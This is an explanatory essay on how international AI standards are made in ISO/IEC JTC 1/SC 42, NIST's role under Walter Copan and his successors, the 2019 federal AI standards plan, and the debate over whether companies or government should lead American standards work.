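# Walter Copan, NIST and the US Role in International AI Standards Bodies

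## How international AI standards are made and where NIST fits in

In October 2017, the US Senate confirmed Walter Copan as director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The position also made him the president's principal adviser on standards policy, as he told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in April 2019 at its hearing *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019). Four months later, NIST submitted the federal plan for AI standards that Executive Order 13859 had called for.

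Committees of experts from different countries write international AI standards, and a group of American companies, agencies and academics decides how the United States votes on them. Despite the adviser's title, no American official decides what goes into a standard, and none alone decides the US vote.

### What a standard is and how a voluntary one gains force

NIST works with two kinds of standard. One is a physical reference for measurement, such as the atomic clocks with which the agency keeps official US time. The other is a documentary standard, which is a text, and AI standards are of this kind. NIST's August 2019 plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, uses the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They call a document a standard if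 it rests on consensus, a recognised organisation has approved it, and it gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that many people can apply again and again. A company's internal rulebook does not meet this definition, and neither does advice that a government agency issues on its own authority. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck of March 2026, also distinguishes agency guidelines from standards. Copan described documentary standards to Congress as "a negotiation process".

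A voluntary consensus standard becomes binding when a contract, regulation or other document requires it, not when a committee publishes it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, can require the supplier to meet a particular standard, and once the contract is signed, the supplier must comply. Federal agencies do the same when they cite standards in procurement, and regulators write standards into rules. James Olthoff, then performing the duties of NIST director, testified in March 2022 (*Setting the Standards*) that regulations contained over 24,000 references to more than 8,000 consensus standards. The count covers all industries, so it shows how common the practice is but very little about AI.

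Governments that sign the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade agree to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these suit the purpose. A country whose rules depart from such a standard may have to justify the difference to its trading partners. The WTO's committee on the agreement has set six principles for deciding which standards count as international, including openness, transparency and consensus. ISO and IEC write their procedures to satisfy these principles.

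### The committee and its secretariat

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on artificial intelligence. In October 2017, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the governing boards of ISO and IEC finished ratifying it that May.

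Countries join through their national standards bodies, as either participating or observing members. Participating members, or P-members, must vote on every formal question and contribute to the work. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members, with six published standards. By September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 49 participating and 26 observing members, with 40 publications, 61 active projects and more than 800 individual experts.

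The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, holds the secretariat. ISO lists Wael Diab, whom JTC 1 appointed at the committee's creation, as chair until the end of 2027. The American secretariat means less than it may appear to, because the *Directives, Part 1*, the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), require both the secretariat and the chair to act "in a purely international capacity", and the chair has no vote.

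Still, the two posts carry a good deal of discretion. The secretariat nominates the chair, draws up agendas and proposes what to do with a draft after comments come in. The chair judges whether consensus exists. But any two P-members who object to the secretariat's plan for a committee draft can force a discussion at a meeting. The rules also limit a person to nine years as chair of a committee, so SC 42 will probably change chairs when Diab's term ends.

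### One project from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 22989, the SC 42 standard on AI concepts and terminology, shows how a text can change during drafting. In August 2019 it was at its third working draft, which NIST quoted in the plan. That draft defined artificial intelligence as the "capability of a system to acquire, process, and apply knowledge", and an AI system as a technical system that uses this capability to solve problems. The 2022 edition defines an AI system as an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people define. A buyer or regulator can check a product against the 2022 wording fairly easily, whereas lawyers could argue at length over whether a piece of software "applies knowledge".

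The steps below follow the 2026 edition of the Directives, which replaced separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. ISO (2026) set October 5, 2026 as the edition's effective date, so 22989 went through the process under earlier editions.

A project begins with a new work item proposal. Proposals can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the top management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation with the closest grade of liaison, which in SC 42 includes the engineers' association IEEE and Consumers International. Companies cannot submit them. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies at least an outline, preferably a first draft, which gives it a head start. P-members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the countries that approve must commit experts to the work. Votes against a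 proposal count only if they include a written justification.

A working group drafts the standard. For 22989, this is Working Group 1, which handles foundational standards. National bodies appoint the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer from an American firm has no formal duty to argue the American position. The group works by consensus until it has a draft ready to circulate.

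National members submit their positions at the committee stage. They get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition does not give anyone a veto. If the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

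The enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies, including those that never joined SC 42, for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can revise it and put a final draft to a six-week ballot, after which nobody may alter the technical content. A project that has not reached this last stage within 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. Standards can also be amended after publication, and NIST staff now contribute to an amendment that extends 22989 to generative AI.

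### How a company's view becomes the American vote

An American chipmaker that objects to a definition in a draft has no vote in SC 42, but it can join the US Technical Advisory Group, which settles the American position. For SC 42, this group is a committee of INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, as well as John Deere, the health insurer and hospital operator Kaiser Permanente, and American arms of Nokia and Mitsubishi Electric. Government agencies and universities may also join, and INCITS lets any member attend SC 42's international meetings.

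The chipmaker can ask the group to nominate experts from the company, because advisory groups nominate the Americans who sit in the international working groups. It can also argue within the group for a US position on the draft. Under ANSI's model rules, in the copy published by the medical-device standards body AAMI, an advisory group votes on the American position at each stage from the first proposal to the final draft. The group's administrator, which ANSI (2025) lists as INCITS, sends the result to ANSI.

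ANSI then casts the vote, because it is the US member of ISO. The US member of IEC is a committee of ANSI, as ANSI's *UNSC/IEC TAGs* explains. In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has only one delegation and one vote.

By this point the chipmaker's objection is one opinion among many. If most of the group disagrees, the United States may vote for the definition the company opposes. If the group is badly split, the United States may abstain, as ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to do when they lack a national consensus.

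### Counting a ballot

To pass, an enquiry draft or final draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

If 30 countries vote, all of them P-members, the two-thirds test alone would allow ten noes, since 20 votes in favour are enough. The quarter test allows only seven, since a quarter of 30 is 7.5. A draft with eight noes therefore fails, although 22 of the 30 countries, or 73 per cent, voted for it.

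When only P-members vote, any draft that passes the quarter test also passes the two-thirds test. When others vote too, a draft can pass the first and fail the second. If 20 of the 30 votes come from P-members and all seven noes are among them, the draft fails because only 13 of the 20 P-members, or 65 per cent, support it.

The rule on technical comments can also change a result. If eight of the 30 P-members vote no but one of them gives no technical comments, that vote is not counted. This leaves seven noes out of 29, or 24 per cent, and the draft passes. A country that wants to block a draft therefore needs engineers who can explain what is wrong with it.

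After eight negative votes, the committee can still revise the text and try again, or publish it as a Technical Specification, a lesser document that may still contain requirements. A Technical Specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no one-quarter limit on negative votes, so the same 22 to 8 split would be enough.

SC 42 has more than 800 experts and 49 P-members, or roughly 16 experts for every participating country. Each country casts one vote, whether it sends one expert or 80. A larger delegation can still have more influence over the text, because its experts can attend more working groups, draft more paragraphs and answer more comments. This matters most early on, before the document reaches the stage where countries can only accept or reject it. A committee may limit this influence by capping the number of experts that each member appoints to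 a working group.

Votes can block a draft, but they are a poor tool for writing one. In the 30-vote ballot, the United States, like any other country, would need seven others to vote with it to block a draft, however many of its experts had worked on it. The number of experts from each country is decent evidence of who shapes drafts but weak evidence of who controls outcomes.

### Why NIST takes part without commanding

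Congress has told federal agencies to look for outside technical standards before imposing their own on suppliers. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, in the clause that Olthoff quoted to Congress, requires agencies to carry out their policies with technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies", unless this would conflict with other law or be impractical. The Act also directs agencies to take part in developing such standards, which makes practical sense because an agency that will have to use a standard has good reason to help write it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, joins the organisations that write toy safety standards.

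Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, turns the policy into guidance for agencies. It describes a proper consensus process as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal and consensus. It also gives the government's reasons for the policy, which NIST reproduced in the 2019 plan: agencies save the cost of writing their own standards, pay less for goods and draw on private expertise, and the country gets standards that serve its economic needs. The Act and the Circular both place duties on federal agencies, but neither gives any agency control over what companies propose or how the US Technical Advisory Group votes.

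NIST's special role in this system is to coordinate. It chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, where federal departments compare their needs, and it trains other agencies' staff in standards work. It supplies measurement research and technical experts, and it can convene companies when a field needs standards faster than the market would produce them. In 2022 nearly 570 of its technical staff, more than a quarter of the total, worked in over 300 standards organisations. Olthoff described the government as "an equal and interested partner" in the system and said that it does not control or direct the system.

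Copan called NIST's role "nonregulatory" in 2019, although some of NIST's own cybersecurity standards are mandatory for federal agencies. Those standards are voluntary for private companies, and NIST cannot make a firm send experts to SC 42 or support a particular draft there. Copan said at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing that each company was free to negotiate for its own strategic needs, and that it was sometimes a challenge to get American firms to speak with one voice.

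## What the 2019 plan asked for and what NIST did in SC 42

NIST had been planning the government's part in AI standards for two months when Copan told the House committee how hard it was to get American firms to take a common position. Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on February 11, 2019, gave the agency 180 days to produce the plan. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join to build American technical leadership, and the opportunities and challenges for that leadership.

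### From the order to the plan

On May 1, NIST published a request for information with 18 topics, including whether the existing reliance on private-sector leadership was adequate. It extended the deadline from May 31 to June 10 after several parties said they needed more time, and it received 97 comments. On May 30, more than 400 people attended a workshop on the plan, about half of them by webcast.

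The workshop's opening panel included speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia, the Center for Data Innovation (a think tank) and the White House science office. All of them wanted a balance between standards and innovation, according to *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), an attendee's account for the National Information Standards Organization (NISO). The smaller discussion groups agreed most about ethics and wanted government agencies to develop ethical standards tied to the technical ones. NIST did not adopt this proposal in its final plan. It reported broad agreement that ethical considerations must factor into AI standards, but said it was unclear how to do this and whether the science was ready.

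NIST released a draft on July 2 and took comments until July 19. Copan said in the announcement that the federal government had "an important role to play, in partnership with industry and academia" in keeping the United States ahead. More than 40 organisations commented, but the final plan kept the draft's basic structure of four recommendations and four levels of engagement.

NIST submitted the final text on August 9, a day before the deadline. Copan's statement appeared three days later in NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. He said the government could help by funding research, cooperating with companies and universities, and taking part in international standards work. He wanted AI standards to be "flexible and inclusive". He did not propose in either statement that the government direct the work.

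### Nine areas and a warning about timing

NIST named nine areas in which AI needed standards: terminology, metrics, methods for testing and reporting performance, data and knowledge, networks, interaction with people, risk management, safety, and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness covers properties such as accuracy, explainability, reliability and security.

NIST found some existing standards in every area except trustworthiness. This makes the field look more mature than it was, because many of those standards were written for other technologies. The example for risk management was a general information security standard. NIST thought terminology, data and metrics were ready for more standards work. It said safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness were in "their formative stages" and needed research first.

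This sorting reflected a concern about timing. If a committee writes a standard too early, it may commit to a method before anyone knows whether the method works. Buyers and regulators then require something that is not fit for purpose, and developers with better ideas have to work around it. If the committee waits too long, companies will already have built products and infrastructure around their own methods, and the market power of established firms can keep a better standard from being adopted.

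In 2019 NIST listed explainability, the ability to give reasons for an AI system's output, among the topics that needed research before standards could be written. In March 2026 NIST still had it in the lowest of three priority tiers, for topics that need "significant foundational work", so a standard written in 2019 would probably have been premature. Terminology, which NIST considered ready for standards in 2019, was in the top tier in 2026 as "urgently needed", and the greater risk now seems to be that a standard will come too late.

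### How an agency should choose and how far it should go

The plan sets criteria for which standards efforts deserve strong federal involvement. Agencies should favour efforts that work by consensus, admit all affected groups and publish clear rules. The resulting standards should be useful worldwide and should not act as trade barriers or lock in one company's technology. NIST also wanted agencies to consider newer routes, such as industry consortia and open-source projects, alongside the formal standards bodies.

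NIST preferred standards that set performance requirements to standards that set design requirements. A performance standard for face recognition, for example, might set a maximum error rate and let the developer choose the algorithm.

Once an agency has chosen an effort, it can engage at one of four levels. The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the agency does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
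| Monitoring | Follows a standards effort | A purchasing office reads drafts that it may later cite in contracts |
| Participating | Comments and contributes, or observes a committee | An agency engineer sends corrections to a draft definition |
| Influencing | Works directly with companies and foreign experts, formally and informally | The engineer persuades several companies to support a test method before the US group votes |
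| Leading | Convenes a group, edits a project, acts as liaison or sits on a governing board | The engineer becomes editor of the standard |

NIST did not expect every agency to lead. It said an agency should first work out where AI matters to its mission and which standards already exist, then use an existing standard if it is suitable and help develop a new one only if there is a gap.

### The four recommendations

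NIST's first recommendation was to improve knowledge, leadership and coordination inside the government. The agency said a White House subcommittee on AI should appoint a standards coordinator, who would collect agencies' needs and check whether current projects met them. It also recommended a career path that rewarded federal employees for standards work. Without one, an engineer who spends years on an international committee may get little credit for it at promotion time.

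The second was research on how to specify trustworthiness in a standard. In its earlier work on emergency-response robots, NIST developed test methods that let buyers compare robots, and the standards body ASTM International then began turning those methods into standards. A committee likewise needs test methods before it can standardise the reliability of AI systems.

NIST also recommended more partnerships with companies and universities, with shared data, benchmarks and test facilities. As part of this, it told agencies to participate more in "targeted venues", especially early on, when committees decide a project's scope and who will lead it. It also recommended promoting American priorities abroad, exchanging information with like-minded countries and tracking foreign governments' standards strategies.

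The plan set no deadlines, budgets or staffing targets for its recommendations. NIST suggested lead agencies for some of them and otherwise left every agency with an interest in AI to consider what it could contribute. This makes it hard to judge whether any agency carried out the plan.

### SC 42 in the plan and in practice

NIST wrote that the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO", or standards developing organisation, "for priority attention". It explained that federal policy leaves each agency to choose according to its needs, and that new standards efforts were starting so quickly that a fixed choice might soon be out of date. SC 42 comes first in the plan's appendix on standards bodies, ahead of IEEE, but NIST presented the appendix as a set of examples drawn from what stakeholders had told it.

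This answered the executive order rather loosely, since the order had asked what bodies agencies should join. NIST supplied tests and an unranked list, so an agency that could spare only one engineer would still have had to decide where to send that person.

In practice, NIST showed more of a preference. In the plan's terms, it was leading SC 42's work on big data and trying to influence the rest of the committee's work. Copan (2020), in *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, testified on March 11 that twelve NIST experts were involved in SC 42 and that NIST was the convener of its work on big data. NIST was also working with Google, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and others in the US Technical Advisory Group.

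Big data was a useful area to lead. When NIST finished the plan, SC 42 had published three documents, all about big data. NIST staff were also taking part in more than a dozen AI standards activities outside SC 42.

Twelve is also a small number for an agency of NIST's size. At the April 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Representative Jim Baird said that over 400 NIST staff regularly took part in international standards work. By that figure, about 3 per cent of them worked on SC 42. Copan did not say how much time the twelve spent on it, and an expert who edits a standard contributes far more than one who comments occasionally.

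### The budget behind the ambition

At the April hearing, four months before NIST called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement", Copan defended a budget that would have shrunk the agency. The request for fiscal 2020 was $686.8 million, including an extra $8 million for AI research, measurement and standards. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Haley Stevens, put the overall cut at about $300 million and said it would mean laying off 400 staff, including 17 per cent of NIST's scientists and engineers.

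Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the full committee, connected the cuts to standards, saying NIST would lay off the experts the country needed in international discussions. She pointed to the previous winter's 35-day government shutdown, which had kept NIST out of international talks on cybersecurity, connected devices and digital connectivity. None of her examples involved AI, so they are evidence of how a funding gap affects NIST's international work in general, not of a setback in SC 42.

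Johnson then asked Copan what the budget would do to American leadership in international standards. Copan replied that NIST would "do the very best it can" with the money it eventually received. The rest of his answer was about failing water and electrical systems, flooded buildings and the cost of maintenance. He did not say what would happen to standards work, perhaps because he was defending the president's request.

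Representative Frank Lucas reminded the hearing that Congress sets the budget, so the layoff figures describe only a proposal. Still, the administration asked for more standards work and a smaller NIST in the same year. The extra AI money would have protected part of the work, and Copan said the request also maintained strong support for cybersecurity. But Stevens cited a proposed cut of 41.2 per cent to NIST's work on advanced communications, networks and scientific data systems.

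### What agencies had done by 2022

In a December 2020 appropriations act, Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days. NIST's *A Report to Congress* is dated March 1, 2022. By then the White House subcommittee had created the post of standards coordinator and given it to Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. A working group on AI standards, with members from across the government, had existed since April 2021.

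Tabassi's office also sent agencies a questionnaire, and the answers are the best evidence on whether the plan had changed what they did. Nearly all said AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some thought greater involvement would be valuable but lacked the resources for it. Agencies also consistently said they needed support from senior leaders. NIST had little reason to exaggerate these problems, since they reflected poorly on a plan it was responsible for coordinating.

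The career path still did not exist. NIST was working with the government's personnel office on a job category for AI, and several departments were "reviewing options".

NIST had made more solid progress on research. It had begun projects on explainability, bias, security and user trust, and had held workshops to agree on terms that standards could later use. The entries under the other two recommendations are harder to credit to the plan. Much of the partnership section lists National Science Foundation grants, some from long-standing programmes. The international section begins with the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had adopted before NIST finished the plan. The report omits the number of federal experts in SC 42, so Congress could not tell whether it had changed from the twelve that Copan had reported two years earlier.

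### Later plans and the zero drafts

NIST has since influenced standards through its own guidance. In 2023 it published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told it to write. It then produced "crosswalks", documents that match parts of the framework to parts of ISO/IEC standards, including the one on AI risk management. A company that follows the framework can use a crosswalk to see how much of an international standard it has covered. Some standards now cite the framework.

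NIST issued a draft of a second plan, on global engagement, in April 2024, received 57 comments and published a revised version that July (Dunietz and Latonero 2025). Governments, businesses, academics and civil society groups contributed, as did the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, after the change of administration, with only minor editorial updates.

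NIST's most direct attempt to speed up standards is the "zero drafts" project, which it announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed text that NIST prepares with public comment before a standards body starts its own project. Stakeholders had told NIST that AI standards were urgent and also needed input from many people who don't normally sit on standards committees. These demands conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST hopes to consult widely first, so that much of the debate has taken place before the committee receives the text.

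The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, revises it and submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until September 16. At the end of July, the testing draft was still an outline.

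The Department of Commerce said in its fiscal 2025 standards report that NIST intended to submit the drafts to SC 42. NIST cannot propose an SC 42 project itself, so it will probably need the US Technical Advisory Group to support each draft. SC 42 can then change the text as it likes.

The pilot took 16 months to produce its first full draft. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, the project could take up to three more years to reach its final stage. NIST will have saved time only if the early consultation makes the committee's negotiations much shorter, and there is no evidence on that yet.

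### NIST's role in SC 42 in 2026

In March 2026 NIST said its contributions to AI standards were "mainly in ISO/IEC SC 42". Its list has 14 SC 42 entries, counting a series on AI testing as one, across five working groups and three joint groups. The topics include synthetic data, reliability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and teamwork between people and machines. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, so NIST was contributing to roughly a quarter of its work.

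The list identifies one NIST editor, on a project to standardise how organisations record AI incidents. That counts as leadership under the 2019 plan, but most of the other work seems to fall under participating or influencing. In fiscal 2025, for example, NIST gave the US Technical Advisory Group detailed comments on 18 drafts and project proposals, according to the Department of Commerce. It also helped write early material on conformity assessment (checking products or organisations against a standard), which fits the plan's advice to get involved while a project is still taking shape. NIST has a stronger position in some other fields. For instance, it chairs SC 42's sister committee on biometrics.

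The number of people doing this work is less clear. NIST's March 2026 list covers projects, not staff, and the AI section of the Commerce report gives no headcount. Copan's figure of twelve is for 2020. The longer list of topics does not prove that the team has grown since then, because one expert can work on several projects.

New support for standards work across NIST is better documented. *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026) describes a new programme that funds proposals from NIST staff for work on international standards in emerging technologies. The programme grew out of an increase in NIST's appropriations in fiscal 2023. The money can pay for research before a standard exists, for setting up an American advisory group or for helping companies use a finished standard. NIST also supports a centre intended to train more people for standards work. In June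 2026, nearly seven years after the plan called for a cadre of trained federal staff, the centre's introductory course was still in development.

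## Should companies or the government lead American standards work?

NIST's new funding programme is for the agency's own staff. A company normally has to pay for any engineer it sends to SC 42, and it decides for itself whether the expense is worthwhile. Supporters of the industry-led approach consider this a strength, since a company that spends its own money on a standard has a strong reason to make it usable. Some critics think national interests get lost among the companies' separate aims. Others worry more that the public has no engineers to represent it.

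### The companies' case

On March 17, 2022, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on American leadership in technical standards. Olthoff testified for NIST. The other witnesses were Mary Saunders of ANSI; Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who had represented more than 150 standards organisations; and Alissa Cooper of the network equipment maker Cisco. Cooper had chaired the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

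Cooper argued that the companies driving innovation are best placed to bring their advances into standards. Cisco alone took part in more than 120 standards organisations. The engineers who build a router or an AI model are more likely than officials to know which requirements are practical and which tests would give meaningless results.

Cooper also thought companies were better judges of timing, and that governments should not decide when a technology is ready for a standard. In her view, it is ready when companies are prepared to bring it to market. One of her examples was the measurement of bias in AI. Saunders, however, said university researchers and federal staff tend to be more involved at the outset, as with AI and quantum computing in JTC 1, and industry perhaps comes in later. The AI work may therefore have started before companies were ready to bring the technology to market,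 which Cooper wanted to wait for.

To show how flexible the system is, Updegrove described the early days of wireless networking, when four or five standards competed, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and HomeRF. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth survived because they suited different uses, and no official had to choose between them. Representative Bill Foster replied that markets don't always settle on the best technology, citing the contest between Betamax and VHS videotapes.

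The claim of openness is harder to assess. Cooper said that any interested party could contribute ideas and that consensus rules kept any single participant from dominating. But Updegrove praised consortia, which companies set up to write a particular standard quickly, partly because American firms almost always lead them and choose their partners. He said those firms' technology then predominates in the standard. This selectivity gives American companies a real advantage, but it also makes it hard to call such a consortium fully open.

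Many of the witnesses' examples came from networking, where products have to work together. As Updegrove said, nobody wants to buy the first telephone. Companies lose sales without a common standard, so they have a strong reason to agree on one. They have less reason to agree on a standard for AI risk management, because a chatbot can sell well without it. The hearing therefore provides good evidence for letting companies lead on interoperability, but much less for letting them lead on safety.

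### Why American firms may not speak "with one voice"

Copan told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in April 2019 that other countries were becoming much more aggressive about taking over the leadership of standards committees. He said the outcomes that mattered most for US leadership were harder to achieve when American companies each negotiated for themselves. He wanted NIST to help coordinate American positions and companies to engage more fully, but he did not ask for the power to instruct them.

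Companies often have good reasons to disagree about standards. Suppose a draft standard would require AI developers to keep detailed records of their training data. A hospital company that buys AI systems would probably welcome this, since it could use the records in its own checks. A company that develops the systems might object that the requirement would be expensive and would reveal trade secrets. Even if both companies belonged to the US Technical Advisory Group, their engineers could argue against each other in SC 42's working groups.

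How much division among Americans harms the United States probably depends on the stage of the standards work. A divided delegation can lose to a united one on a close ballot or when a committee is choosing a project's leader. During drafting, disagreement among Americans may improve the text. Copan did not name an AI standard on which the lack of a unified position had hurt the country, so the problem is plausible but its size is unknown.

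### Who pays to take part

A firm that sends nobody to a committee can still use the finished standard. Economists call this a free-rider problem, in which people who share in a benefit leave others to pay for it.

The problem is worst for small firms. Suppose a better test method would save American suppliers $2 million, and sending an engineer to negotiate for it costs $150,000. A company with 30 per cent of the market would save $600,000, so it will send someone even if nobody else contributes. A company with 1 per cent would save only $20,000, so it would lose $130,000 by going. If the market consisted of a hundred companies of this size, none would go alone, although together they would save about 13 times the cost.

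Small companies can leave standards work to a large company in their market. But the large company will negotiate for the test method that suits it best, which might require a laboratory that its small competitors can't afford. The small companies save the cost of attending meetings, but they may pay more later to comply with the standard.

Olthoff told the 2022 hearing that companies faced "very tough choices" about standards work because the benefits may not be clear in the short term. Updegrove said small and medium-sized firms often take part but lack resources, so financial support would probably help them. He was less hopeful about start-ups, because their founders usually know little about standards, they often work in secret, and they may not yet have patents on their technology.

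Patents can give a company a private return on standards work. In *Measuring What Matters*, his July 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Copan (2026) emphasised standard-essential patents, which cover technology that anyone following a particular standard has to use. The owner can charge royalties to recover some of the cost of research and committee work. Copan objected to moves in the European Union and China towards government control of these royalties. He put the 2023 US trade surplus in intellectual assets at over $130 billion, but that figure does not measure how much companies earned from taking part in standards work.

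Copan's main example was mobile telecommunications, but patent royalties are probably a weaker incentive to take part in AI standards work. Updegrove told the House subcommittee that royalties are normal in consumer electronics, whereas companies usually make patents for internet and web standards available without charge. Much of SC 42's work, such as terminology and risk management, seems to offer little to patent. Royalties also divide American firms, because some collect them and others pay them. Stronger patent rights might therefore bring more companies into standards work without helping them agree on a common position.

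### A foundation for American experts

In December 2024, Copan proposed another way to get more Americans into standards committees in *To counter China and support national security, Congress must empower NIST*, an op-ed he wrote with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They asked Congress to pass the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, or EPIC Act, which would create a non-profit foundation that could raise philanthropic money to support NIST's work. They wanted the foundation to support American experts in international standards work, especially those from small and medium-sized firms. They said that NIST could not do this directly because the American approach is industry-led by design, and that China's government was already paying its own experts.

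Several other agencies have foundations. The one linked to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised nearly $600 million early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Copan and Fist put the average return of agency foundations at $67 for every federal dollar. A foundation for standards would probably not do as well, since donors are likely to give more readily to fight a pandemic than to send engineers to standards meetings.

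The bill's supporters included Copan and three other former NIST directors (House Science Committee Democrats, *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*), as well as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*EPIC Act Support Letter House*, 2024). Copan and Fist hoped Congress would pass it as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Congress did not, and Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte reintroduced the bill on April 1, 2025 (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Help NIST Lead*, 2025). It is unclear how far the second attempt got. In July 2026 Copan asked the Senate for incentives for "companies large and small" to take part in standards work, but his written testimony mentioned neither the bill nor the foundation.

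Officially, the foundation would keep the approach industry-led. Many of the experts would still come from companies, the US Technical Advisory Group would still decide the American vote, and NIST would gain no formal power over either. In practice, much would depend on who chose the experts. If the foundation followed NIST's priorities, the government would gain some influence over the American delegation without giving orders. If large AI companies were the main donors, they might favour experts who shared their views, which would defeat the purpose of helping small firms. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the foundation to publish its selection criteria and donors, and by forbidding it to tell experts how to argue or vote.

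But that last rule would also limit what the foundation could achieve. More firms would take part in standards work, but each would still negotiate for itself. The proposal addresses the cost of taking part but leaves the problem Copan described in 2019 unsolved, and might make it slightly worse.

Representative Randy Feenstra had already described a more direct method at the 2022 hearing. A proposal in the NIST for the Future Act would let NIST award peer-reviewed grants to companies, nonprofits and universities for international standards work. Grants would involve the government more openly than a foundation would, but Congress could more easily check who received the money and why. They also seem a simpler way to address free-riding, a standard reason for public spending.

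### How far public direction should go

Supporters of firmer public direction can cite Updegrove's own remark that industry is good at starting standards work "when they can make money". Some standards, such as a common way to report AI failures, matter to the country even if no company expects to profit from them. Others may take ten years to pay off, which is a long time for a corporate standards team to defend its budget. A multinational's interests may also differ from those of the United States. Even if every company makes a sensible choice for itself, nobody may be covering a committee that matters to the country. Olthoff made a milder version of this argument when he said that, without a strategy for emerging technologies, somebody else would fill the vacuum.

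In 2022 some members of Congress wanted to replace NIST as the coordinator of American standards work. One Senate proposal would have had the State Department coordinate American engagement in international standards for information and communications technology. Another bill would have given the lead to the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency. All four witnesses at the House hearing preferred to keep NIST as coordinator, mainly because of its technical knowledge.

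The witnesses were more open to a national strategy, though they objected to one that would take decisions about standards away from companies. When Representative Jim Baird asked about a strategy, Cooper said it would be useful as long as it stayed at a high level and let industry experts choose which technologies to standardise, and when and where. Saunders pointed out that the United States had had a standards strategy for 20 years, written with input from government and industry. She thought the government could usefully add a clear statement of its own priorities.

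Saunders also gave examples of agencies setting priorities without taking over the drafting. The Defense Department worked with ANSI for five years on a roadmap of the standards needed for additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The Federal Aviation Administration did similar work on unmanned aircraft. In both cases, the agency set out to identify gaps and then address them with the private sector. This looks like a workable model for AI, although Saunders did not say how good the resulting standards were.

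More government control would be riskier. Updegrove warned against proposed laws that would require standards bodies to prove that their governance reflected democratic values. If the United States could impose its own mandates on international bodies, he asked, why couldn't the European Union, China or Russia? Similarly, if the US government told American experts what to say in SC 42, it would have little basis to object when other governments did the same with theirs.

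By 2026 Copan was calling for a national science and innovation strategy and better coordination between agencies, which was more public strategy than he had asked for in 2019. He wanted the country to build on its free-market economy and still did not call for government control.

### People who bear the risk but do not attend

A national strategy would not necessarily help the public, since the government might simply promote the aims of its largest companies. Consensus in SC 42 depends on the absence of sustained opposition, and people who are not at the meeting can't object. Developers, suppliers and large customers could therefore follow the rules and still agree on a text that fails to protect everyone else.

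Suppose a working group is deciding whether companies should have to record near misses as well as AI incidents that cause harm. Developers would bear the cost. Millions of people would benefit, but each would gain only a little, and few of them know the working group exists. Their free-rider problem is worse than that of small firms, which at least have sales to protect. Researchers who study AI risk may understand the stakes, but years of committee work probably help an academic career less than publications do.

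Cooper's example of bias is a difficult case for the industry-led approach. She wanted companies to decide when a standard for measuring bias was ready, but the people a biased hiring system rejects are not its customers, so commercial demand for the standard could come late or never.

Some of the companies concerned accept part of this criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote that the laboratories building the most capable models "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He wanted to replace that arrangement with democratically accountable standards and independent verification. The admission is significant because OpenAI now writes such rules for itself, though Lehane was describing the laboratories' own practices and not SC 42.

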